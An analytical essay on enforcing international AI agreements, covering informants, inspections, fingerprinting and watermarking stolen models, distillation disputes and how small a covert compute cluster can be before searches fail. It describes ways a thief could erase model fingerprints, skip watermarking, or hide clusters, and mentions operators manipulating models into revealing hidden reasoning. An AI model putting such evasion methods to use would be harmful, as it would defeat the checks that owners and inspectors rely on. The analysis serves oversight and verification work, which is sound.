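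The fine for running a covert cluster might be too small to fund a whistleblower's reward, so governments would probably have to fund the rewards themselves. Scher proposes adding anonymous reporting channels and guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Curveball, who fabricated claims about Iraqi biological weapons, had sought asylum in Germany, which shows the risk of offering it before anyone has checked the story. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation.

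Baker and colleagues list potential informants besides AI engineers, including construction workers, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff. But a 100-chip cluster in a rented room may have no construction crew, and its electrician may not be able to tell it from ordinary servers. Many of these people would recognize a violation only if they knew what the operator had declared.

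Interviews could help with that. An inspector could show employees the declarations that concern their own work and ask whether they are accurate. Interviewees may also reveal something by accident or contradict one another. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claims. Scher also considers polygraphs, which the CIA and NSA require for all personnel, but notes that scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. Iraq is a reason not to give polygraphs much weight, since analysts disbelieved many officials there who were telling the truth.

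### Can informants speak in an authoritarian state?

An authoritarian government can deter informants by watching its employees' phones and computers and punishing their relatives, and it can choose people with strong reasons to stay loyal. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan in 1995 and was killed soon after he returned to Iraq the next year. Democracies also punish people who reveal secret programs. Israel abducted the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu and imprisoned him for 18 years after he described its weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986.

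Baker and colleagues would require the government to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby building that inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the government could not identify an informant from the timing. Inspectors would check publications and social media to see whether the government was sending the right people. This could work for known AI companies, but a secret team would not be on the list of employees to send. Baker and colleagues also doubt that rewarding and protecting informants would be enough if the government made a major effort to select loyal staff and limit what each person knows.

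The inspections in Iraq tested part of this idea. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview scientists without Iraqi officials present, and to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews. Few scientists agreed to speak without a witness or a tape recorder, and no interviews took place abroad. The right to a private interview did little for scientists who expected to go on living under the same government.

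### Challenge inspections

Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which one party to an agreement demands at short notice, usually because it suspects a particular site. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants for buildings, files and computers. Experiments tend to leave notes and logs, so a search could reveal a project even after the chips were gone.

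The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The other member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Accusing another state hurts the accuser politically, and more so if the inspectors find nothing.

The convention's timetable would also be too slow for a small cluster. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter the suspected site, although the host must start recording vehicles leaving the site much earlier. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the servers for 100 chips weigh less than two tonnes and fit in one truck. A 1,000-chip cluster would be harder to remove without a trace, because its chillers and heavy power cables would remain. A domestic regulator with a warrant could avoid much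 of this problem by arriving unannounced.

A state might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself, and that inspectors could presume it was a sign of a more serious violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be reasonable for an isolated warehouse but much weaker for a military base or intelligence headquarters, where a state might have many other secrets to protect.

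## Can a stolen model be recognized by its outputs and effects?

If a thief sells access to a stolen model or builds a public product on it, investigators can test the model without entering the building where it runs. They can send the same prompts to it and to the owner's copy and compare the answers. Cluster size hardly matters for this comparison, because a copy on one server answers the same way as a copy on a thousand. If the thief uses the model only internally, investigators have to look for its effects, such as cyberattacks beyond a group's known abilities.

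### Recognizing a model by its mistakes

Fingerprinting relies on answers that are consistent but unusual. Most good models answer that Paris is the capital of France, so that answer reveals little about where a model came from. *Forty Questions* (2026) asks models for one-word answers and records each model's most common answer to each question. On 89 percent of the questions, the most common answers from 14 models matched those from runs weeks to three months earlier, so a fingerprint can last long enough for an investigation.

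*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes as the original. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps those that the original gets wrong in a consistent way, whatever the order of the options. It then drops those on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The best 40 become the fingerprint. The suspect answers each of these with the options in several orders, and its score is the share of answers that match the original's.

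In one example, the original model was Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A version further trained to follow instructions matched it on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Alibaba model matched it on 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the counts were 32 and 21, so most of the method's ability to distinguish the two comes from choosing the questions well.

Other tests compare the probabilities that models assign to tokens. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how often two models agree on the next token and checks whether unrelated models agree less often. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens that each model ranks highest. In its tests, a related pair of models scored higher than an unrelated pair about 86 percent of the time, which is much better than chance but too unreliable to support an accusation.

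### How often are the tests wrong?

| Test | Models | Related models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | more than 600, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters | 80–90% | 5–10% of the models flagged |
| Zhang and colleagues | 56, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | 88% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues, with varied prompts and settings | 91 setups of 14 models | 94% | 1% of unrelated pairs |

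The false alarm figures in the first row cannot be compared with the others because they also depend on how many of the tested models were related.

The 56 models in the second row included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. Zhang and colleagues' method detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (88 percent), while four older methods detected between 7 and 19 percent at the same false alarm rate. Much of that gap arose because the original and suspect models received prompts in different formats. When the formats matched, the best older method detected 82 percent of the pairs and the new one detected 90 percent.

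Models with similar training data can also look related when neither descends from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applied Nikolić and colleagues' similarity measure to two small Pythia models from separate training runs. The two models agreed 79.8 percent of the time, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned version only 77.1 percent of the time. The test put the odds of the two models agreeing that often by chance at about 1 in 100,000, so it would have wrongly declared them related.

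A 1 percent false alarm rate is also too high for a broad search. If a company tested 1,000 services and one of them ran its stolen model, the test would probably flag that one and about ten that didn't run it. The company would need other evidence to tell which one did. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on their score alone.

The American company Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 as its own and has not named a base model for it. *Forty Questions* found that Palmyra's answers resemble those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B more than those of any other model tested, and vice versa. Palmyra could be a descendant of Qwen3, but the paper notes that the match doesn't prove it. Writer's service also bills for 243 input tokens when the user sends one line, so hidden instructions may be shaping the answers.

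These tests probably work best on a thief who doesn't try to evade them. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator hasn't altered the model or filtered the questions. They suggest using private question sets to make evasion harder. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, while a stolen frontier model might have more than a hundred times as many. Larger models make fewer mistakes on ordinary exam questions, so investigators would probably need harder ones.

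### Marks planted before the theft

An owner can make a model easier to recognize by planting a mark in it. In a common design, the owner trains the model to give a secret response to a secret trigger phrase. If the model is stolen, the owner can send the trigger to any suspicious service. If the secret response is long and random, an unrelated model would almost never produce it by chance, so a match would be much stronger evidence than a set of shared mistakes. To show that the mark came before the accusation, the owner could deposit a hash of the trigger and response with a third party in advance.

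A thief's changes to the model can erase the mark. *KinGuard* (2026) fine-tuned marked models on three public data sets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. One older kind of mark disappeared, and another became unreliable. *KinGuard*'s own mark, which the owner trains into the model as a body of knowledge instead of a single trigger and response, survived better. It also worked when the testers deleted a tenth of the characters in their questions.

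*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks still worked after quantization, and that most models kept them through fine-tuning on two public data sets. These results are encouraging, but both papers tested their own methods against fairly light training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and a thief with a serious research program might fine-tune a stolen model on a similar scale. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have also developed fine-tuning methods that remove triggers while keeping the model useful.

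### Why stolen weights can write without a watermark

Sometimes investigators have only a piece of text, such as a fraudulent email, and cannot query the model. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a model's owner recognize text the model generated. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common kind. For each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software slightly favors the green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

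If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *T* ÷ 2 green ones. The strength of the evidence is

z = (green tokens − T ÷ 2) ÷ (√T ÷ 2).

In a 200-token message with 130 green tokens, *z* is 4.2. Unmarked text would reach that score less than once in 50,000 messages.

Software separate from the weights adds this kind of watermark by raising the probabilities of the green tokens before it picks each token. Someone who steals the weights can run them with software that skips this step, even if they also stole the original software.

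A watermark in an attacker's text would suggest that the attacker used the owner's normal service, perhaps through a reseller, rather than stolen weights. A missing watermark is weak evidence either way, because the text could have come from a stolen copy, an unmarked model or a second model that reworded it. Yoon and colleagues cite attacks that imitate a company's watermark to frame the company.

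The owner could instead train the pattern into the weights, so a stolen copy would keep producing it. But Yoon and colleagues expect even brief further training to erase such a faint statistical signal.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Investigators who seize a server or find a suspicious model published online can compare the model's weights directly with the original's. *modelDNA* (2026) does this from small samples of the weight files, without an AI chip. It estimates whether the model is a copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned version, a merger of several models or an unrelated model.

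A public dispute in July 2025 showed that even this evidence can be hard to interpret. In a paper posted on GitHub under the name HonestAGI, Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had built its 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. They measured how widely the weights vary in certain parts of each layer, which gives each model a characteristic curve from first layer to last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

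zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied the next day that it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

The correlation is suggestive, but Yoon and colleagues compared only twelve models and gave no false alarm rate. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9. The copyright notice shows that Huawei reused some code, which it could have done without reusing the weights. *modelDNA* reports that people argued over the 0.927 correlation for days until someone compared it with scores for unrelated models. It therefore publishes such a comparison with every result.

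Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so nobody would have needed to steal them, and anyone could check the comparison. For a stolen closed model, only the owner has the original, so outsiders would have to trust the owner's result or find a neutral party that both sides would allow to examine the weights.

### Distillation looks similar but isn't theft of weights

A developer that trains its model on another model's answers may copy that model's habits, mistakes and style along with its skills. This is the main source of confusion when trying to recognize a stolen model by its behavior. The developer never sees the other model's weights, as LawAI points out, so resemblance alone doesn't prove that anyone stole them.

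On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models. The memo described "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around OpenAI's defenses, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

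Anthropic attributed the campaigns through IP addresses, account details and other technical traces, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These records are better evidence than a resemblance between models, but Anthropic could collect them only because the accused companies had to use its service. Someone running stolen weights would leave no such records with the owner.

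None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Moonshot responded in July, after White House official Michael Kratsios accused it of copying Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record, since the two releases were only 15 days apart, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The short gap is weaker evidence against copying than it sounds, because Fable had been available earlier, before Anthropic shut it off in June. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, also denied the charge and credited K3's gains to its original architecture, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

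China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the American accusations as lacking evidence and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). Researchers elsewhere also saw too little evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI can compare K3 with its own models, so his caution suggests that resemblance alone doesn't settle the question quickly.

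The American government was more specific in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged in a joint advisory that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3. Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent, however. It says DeepSeek gathered training data from a list of American models by mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. eSecurity Planet reported that China rejected the advisory too and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique.

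Developers also distill other models openly, so resemblances can pass from one model to the next. The American company Thinking Machines Lab began post-training its Inkling model with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Asia Times. If Kimi had acquired traits from an American model, Inkling could have inherited them without its developer contacting that model's owner.

Several kinds of evidence together could separate a stolen model from an imitation:

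| Evidence | Stolen weights | Distillation | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar answers and mistakes | very likely | likely, with enough data | possible |
| Response to a secret trigger | likely, unless the thief removed it | very unlikely | very unlikely |
| Closely matching weights | very likely, even after light fine-tuning | unlikely | unlikely |
| Many suspicious requests to the owner's service | not needed | likely | not needed |

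A secret trigger helps distinguish a stolen model from a distilled one because a distiller wouldn't know to ask for it. Owners can also mark their model's normal answers so that the mark carries over to an imitation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) does this by choosing words that a model trained on the answers is especially likely to learn to use. In a test with math problems, it cut the expected false positive rate from about 9 percent to 1 percent at the same answer quality. An owner who used both kinds of mark could test for theft and distillation separately.

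Distillation may become a less common explanation for similar outputs if owners get better at preventing it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But distillers also adapt. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, manipulated its models into revealing the hidden reasoning behind their answers, without breaking into its systems. An imitation trained on such reasoning might resemble the original more closely.

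A thief could also train a second model on a stolen model's outputs and release only the second model. To an investigator, it would look like the product of ordinary distillation, except that the owner might find no record of anyone collecting enough outputs to train it. The missing record would be weak evidence of theft, because resellers can spread requests over thousands of accounts.

### What can a sudden jump in ability reveal?

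If investigators can't query the model, they can check whether a company or government has suddenly become better at something. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood argues that such a steady gap is a natural result of distillation and unlikely to come from independent work.

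The steady gap is consistent with distillation, but it also has ordinary explanations. Chinese developers can read American research and study American products, and copying an idea takes time. Stolen weights should produce a different pattern, because whoever held them would catch up with the stolen model at once instead of following it by several months.

A sudden jump in a public model's performance is still hard to interpret. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first model with published weights to top a leaderboard for building web pages, ahead of the closed models. ifeng reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was critical of the release, acknowledged that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance. Better methods, more chips or a narrow focus on web design could all have contributed. Because Moonshot published the weights, Anthropic and OpenAI can at least compare them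 with their own, which they couldn't do with a model kept secret.

Actions that no known model could support would be better evidence. According to Lohn, in April 2026 only organizations with early access could use Mythos, and Anthropic had not released the full list of software flaws the model had found. If attackers had begun using many of the undisclosed flaws, investigators would have had good reason to suspect a theft. They would still have needed to determine whether the thief took the model or just the list, and whether another model had found the flaws independently. Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind the leading American ones, so within months the same attacks might have come from a model that wasn't stolen.

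### The rise in AI-assisted hacking

It is difficult to tell from an AI-assisted attack whether the attacker used a stolen model. eSecurity Planet reports that attackers increasingly use AI agents to scout targets, steal passwords and carry out other stages of an attack. These agents could be running on a stolen model, a cheap open one, or a commercial one reached through a reseller.

Such a rise could happen without any stolen models. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars. Resold access is also plentiful. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of other customers. The American advisory describes a gray market of such resellers, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. Even if investigators could prove that an attacker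 had used Claude, the most likely explanation would be a resold account.

Lohn describes an earlier campaign in which a Chinese attacker linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, to attack real targets. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. The campaign came to light because the attacker used Anthropic's models through its service. If the attacker had run a stolen copy, the victims might have seen the same attacks, but Anthropic would have had no account to investigate.

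The effects of a small stolen deployment could easily go unnoticed against this background. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of 100 H200s can run about 140 coding agents. Those agents could do serious damage to a few targets without noticeably changing national figures for cyberattacks. Investigators at one of the targets would be the most likely to notice, but they would see the attacker's actions and not the model behind them.

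### A model that never leaves the office

A careful holder may use a stolen model without leaving any public sign of it. An intelligence agency could use the model to translate intercepted messages, search documents or write software for its own staff. A company could use it to choose experiments and then publish only the successful results, which would look like the work of good researchers. In either case, outsiders could not query the model or collect its text.

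The holder of a stolen model might even avoid using what it had learned from it. During the Second World War, Britain often sent out a reconnaissance plane before attacking a convoy it had located by reading German messages, so that the ships' crews would see the plane and have an ordinary explanation for the attack. A government with a stolen model would have a similar reason to hold back its most revealing discoveries, especially if exposure would lead to fixes for the flaws the model had found.

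Mahmood cites a report in which insiders say foreign states regularly steal the weights of frontier models. If they are right, the effects of these thefts have not yet led to a publicly confirmed case. Investigators would probably need an informant or traces of the original theft to find a stolen model that its holder uses only in ways that don't expose it.

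## At what cluster size does detection fail?

Searches from outside a building start to fail somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, even when nobody is hiding the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters of 10,000 are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They don't think inspectors can rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 if its operator is actively concealing it. The table combines their ratings of the three main physical methods.

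| H100-equivalents | Satellites | Aircraft | Electricity records | Any of the three, if the operator conceals the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | effective | effective | effective | partly effective |
| 10,000 | effective | effective | partly effective | ineffective |
| 1,000 | ineffective | partly effective | partly effective | ineffective |
| 100 | ineffective | ineffective | ineffective | ineffective |

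These ratings are judgments, not measured detection rates. The 10,000 figure is based on the single image classifier described earlier, which shows that detection is possible at that size but can't establish the smallest detectable cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten are less sure about concealed clusters, which they say researchers have not investigated enough.

They also give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They expect investigators could trace many of the chips that Epoch AI has not matched to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster built from those chips could be ten times the largest size in the table. The limit also assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden, but a government could order a company to move its chips to a secret site.

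### Better chips raise the limit

Satellites and electricity meters detect a cluster by its heat and power use, so the size at which they fail is measured in megawatts. Each generation of chips fits more computing power into 10 MW. According to Epoch AI, Google's data center in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and Epoch projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW. Its computing power would be about four and a half times as large, while its power use would grow by two-thirds.

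If Google keeps the existing chips, the expansion adds 705,000 H100-equivalents on 158 MW. The last row of the table shows what a cluster made entirely of such chips could fit into the same power.

| | kW per H100-equivalent | In 10 MW | In 1 MW | In 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, existing site | 1.19 | 8,400 | 840 | 84 |
| Omaha, projected site | 0.44 | 23,000 | 2,300 | 230 |
| Omaha, added capacity only | 0.22 | 45,000 | 4,500 | 450 |

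At the efficiency of the added capacity, a cluster could have 45,000 H100-equivalents before it reached the 10 MW above which satellites become reliable.

Someone building a covert cluster might not get chips this efficient. Google probably fills the site mostly with chips of its own design, which are harder for an outsider to buy than Nvidia's. Nvidia's GB300s use about 2 kW and provide about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, so a 10 MW cluster of them would provide about 12,500 H100-equivalents. A cluster of smuggled H100s would have no such efficiency gain.

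For running a finished model, newer chips can help even more than these figures suggest, because they also have more memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous ability. An agreement would therefore have to lower its thresholds over time, while better chips would increase the computing power that could escape a search.

### How do proposed thresholds compare?

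Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared specify thresholds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest. The other three are a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Some state their limits in FLOP per second, which the table converts to H100s. The third column assumes the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

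| Proposal | Training run it would ban | H100s needed to reach that size in a year | Cluster it would ban | Cluster it would monitor or license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | not specified | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | not specified | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

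All three monitoring or licensing thresholds are below the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The lowest, 16 H100s, is about 600 times smaller than that size. Two servers can hold that many chips and draw only 16 to 22 kW, so no physical search is likely to find them. Even the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to enforce by searching for buildings, because 80 H100s in an ordinary commercial building could do a run that large in a year.

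A low threshold can still be useful if inspectors enforce it through declarations and chip tracking instead of searches. A threshold of 16 H100s would put most data center chips on record, though not those that disappeared before the agreement.

None of these size limits would cover the smallest useful deployment of a stolen model. One server of eight H200s can hold a trillion-parameter model and counts as eight H100-equivalents, half the lowest threshold. An agreement could ban running unauthorized models on clusters of any size, but it would need a way to find them that doesn't rely on a size limit.

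### Can several weak tests find one small cluster?

Suppose there is one hidden 1 MW cluster among 30,000 look-alikes. That is the upper end of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten give for the number of data centers worldwide above 1 MW. An investigator has a test that catches 90 percent of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites. The first pass flags about 300 innocent sites:

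30,000 × 0.01 = 300.

The investigator then runs a second test on the flagged sites only. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about three innocent sites remain flagged, and a third such test leaves almost none.

At 100 kW, far more buildings resemble a cluster. Hundreds of thousands of American businesses may have a similar steady load, so the worldwide total could plausibly be three million.

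| Tests completed | Chance the cluster is still on the list | Innocent sites left, of 30,000 | Innocent sites left, of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 81% | 3 | 300 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.03 | 3 |
| 4 | 66% | fewer than 0.001 | 0.03 |

The investigator therefore needs only one more test to remove a hundred times as many look-alikes. However, each test also has a 10 percent chance of dropping the real cluster, so an investigator who runs four tests will lose it about a third of the time.

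This matters when a search finds nothing. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking that one hidden cluster and none are equally likely. If three tests and a visit to every site still on the list turn up nothing, the chance that a cluster exists would fall only from 50 to 21 percent. Visiting every site that *any* of the three tests flags would catch the cluster 99.9 percent of the time, but it would also mean visiting about 900 innocent sites in the first case and 89,000 in the second.

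### Are the tests independent?

The table depends heavily on the assumption that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent because a cluster that looks ordinary in one may stand out in the other. That is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't mean that innocent buildings trigger the two tests independently. A refrigerated warehouse has large cooling equipment, stays warm on a winter night and uses a lot of electricity around the clock, all because it keeps food cold. If one test wrongly flags it as a cluster, the others may well flag it too.

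Suppose the first test still flags 1 percent of innocent sites, but each later test flags half of those that remain. Among 30,000 look-alikes, three tests would leave 75 innocent sites. Among three million, they would leave 7,500, too many for most inspectorates to visit. Only three would be left if each later test also flagged just 1 percent of the remaining sites.

The problem is worse with ordinary data centers. A lawful data center contains the same kind of equipment as a covert cluster, so a second measurement of its heat or power would hardly help. The 30,000 sites in the example are all data centers, and physical tests might leave nearly all of them on the list. Investigators would make more progress with other evidence, such as a treaty declaration, a record of who bought the chips, or an explanation from the owner that they could check.

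The 90 percent catch rate is also optimistic for a small site, since the image classifier caught none of the four sites below 10 MW. An operator hiding a cluster will probably try to defeat several tests at once. If concealment cut the catch rate to 30 percent per test, the cluster would still be on the investigator's short list after three rounds of screening only 2.7 percent of the time.

### How much computing power could China divert?

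The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power a state could hide in total. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the United States and China agreeing in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and China then trying to cheat. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, although it does intend to predict what would happen if governments followed it.

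China could obtain an estimated 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval, so there is an estimated one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that China is competent at hiding chips and the United States is competent at tracking them.

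In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate was 1.5 million, or about 0.75 percent of the world total, before allowing for any chance that the United States finds the project later. In the branch that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000.

Past smuggling suggests that these amounts are plausible. Epoch AI compares its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents with the entire computing power of xAI at the end of 2025. Those chips would be only 0.33 percent of the scenario's total in 2029. A state that began preparing more than a year ahead could add smuggled chips to whatever it diverted just before the agreement.

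The second part of the model estimates what a covert project could do with its chips. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so a project with 500,000 has roughly 1/200 of the computing power used by all other AI research. Computing power is a main driver of progress in the model, so the covert project is expected to advance very slowly. In the scenario, it reaches superintelligence in about 2044.

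The plan also requires AI companies to publish their research, which lets a covert project copy new methods. To limit this, the plan steers companies toward improving their models through larger training runs, which the covert project doesn't have the chips to match.

### What do critics say?

Critics have asked why the covert project would need more than ten years when, in the scenario's open race, superintelligence would have arrived in 2031, about a year after the pause takes effect. The reply is that the covert project would be short of chips. That is reasonable if progress continues to depend on very large experiments, but a better method could let the project do much more with the same chips.

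Some critics expect researchers to find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they published it, a limit on giant clusters would no longer prevent anyone from building such an AI, and a secret project could easily copy the algorithm. Supporters of the limit reply that most past progress in algorithms has depended on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make this discovery. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because the worry is about a method unlike the current ones.

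Another objection compares chips to the human brain. By one estimate, a brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to the top speed of one H100. By this measure, 1.5 million H100-equivalents have the raw computing power of 1.5 million human brains. Nobody knows how to make a chip learn as well as a person, so the comparison doesn't give a date. But it suggests that the covert project may be limited mainly by its methods rather than its chips.

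Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that substantial uncertainty remains about the estimate and that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects. Larsen expects that more work could greatly improve the analysis.

The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is a share of the world's computing power, so it represents a larger share of China's own. Epoch's smuggling figures imply that China had about 9 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. If that share stayed the same, the estimate would equal about 1 to 15 percent of China's computing power, and inspectors might be monitoring as little as 85 percent of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, gives a higher figure, stating that the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

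### Optimists and pessimists

Optimists argue that a state can't hide enough chips to gain a decisive lead. Astral Codex Ten describes the world's AI chips as mostly sitting in data centers the size of small cities, with customer records to help trace the rest. A covert project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become dangerous, which would give other countries time to make advanced AI safe under the agreement. According to the scenario, other countries would also very likely discover a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents during that time, although this claim is less certain.

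A large project can't escape detection just by using small buildings. If China split 1.5 million H100-equivalents into clusters of 1,000, it would need 1,500 sites. Even if each site had only a 1 percent independent chance of discovery, searchers would almost certainly find at least one. Inspectors would then know to keep looking, but the discovery might not settle the matter, because the government could blame a private smuggler, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how other countries should respond to a violation.

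Pessimists such as Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the smallest cluster that could do harm shrinks, searches will fail before any other part of enforcement. Optimists largely agree. Astral Codex Ten writes that agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, since anyone could be hiding a few such machines. The two camps disagree mainly about how soon that will happen and whether an agreement can delay it.

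Much of that disagreement is irrelevant for stolen models, because the model's owner has already done the expensive training. Even the low end of the AI Futures Project's interval, 200,000 H100-equivalents, would fill 2,000 clusters of 100 chips. If the chips were H200s, together they could run about 280,000 coding agents at the Artificial Analysis rate. A private group might need only one of those clusters, which would be much harder to find than any one of China's 1,500 sites.

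The value of hidden chips also depends on how much computing power everyone else has. A defender of the scenario argued that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of monitored ones. The same hidden chips could matter much more if governments had dismantled the chip industry, because the covert project would have few competitors. A strict agreement could therefore make a small hidden cluster more valuable, even if it left fewer chips to hide.

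Declared data centers may hide more unauthorized work than secret ones. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job and report how much of their computing power goes to research, customers and other uses. They argue that basic reporting would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If the same error applied to all 200 million H100-equivalents in the 2029 scenario, it would be 12 million, eight times the median estimate for a Chinese diversion. Rerunning a random sample of recorded jobs could still expose a stolen model that uses far less computing power than that.
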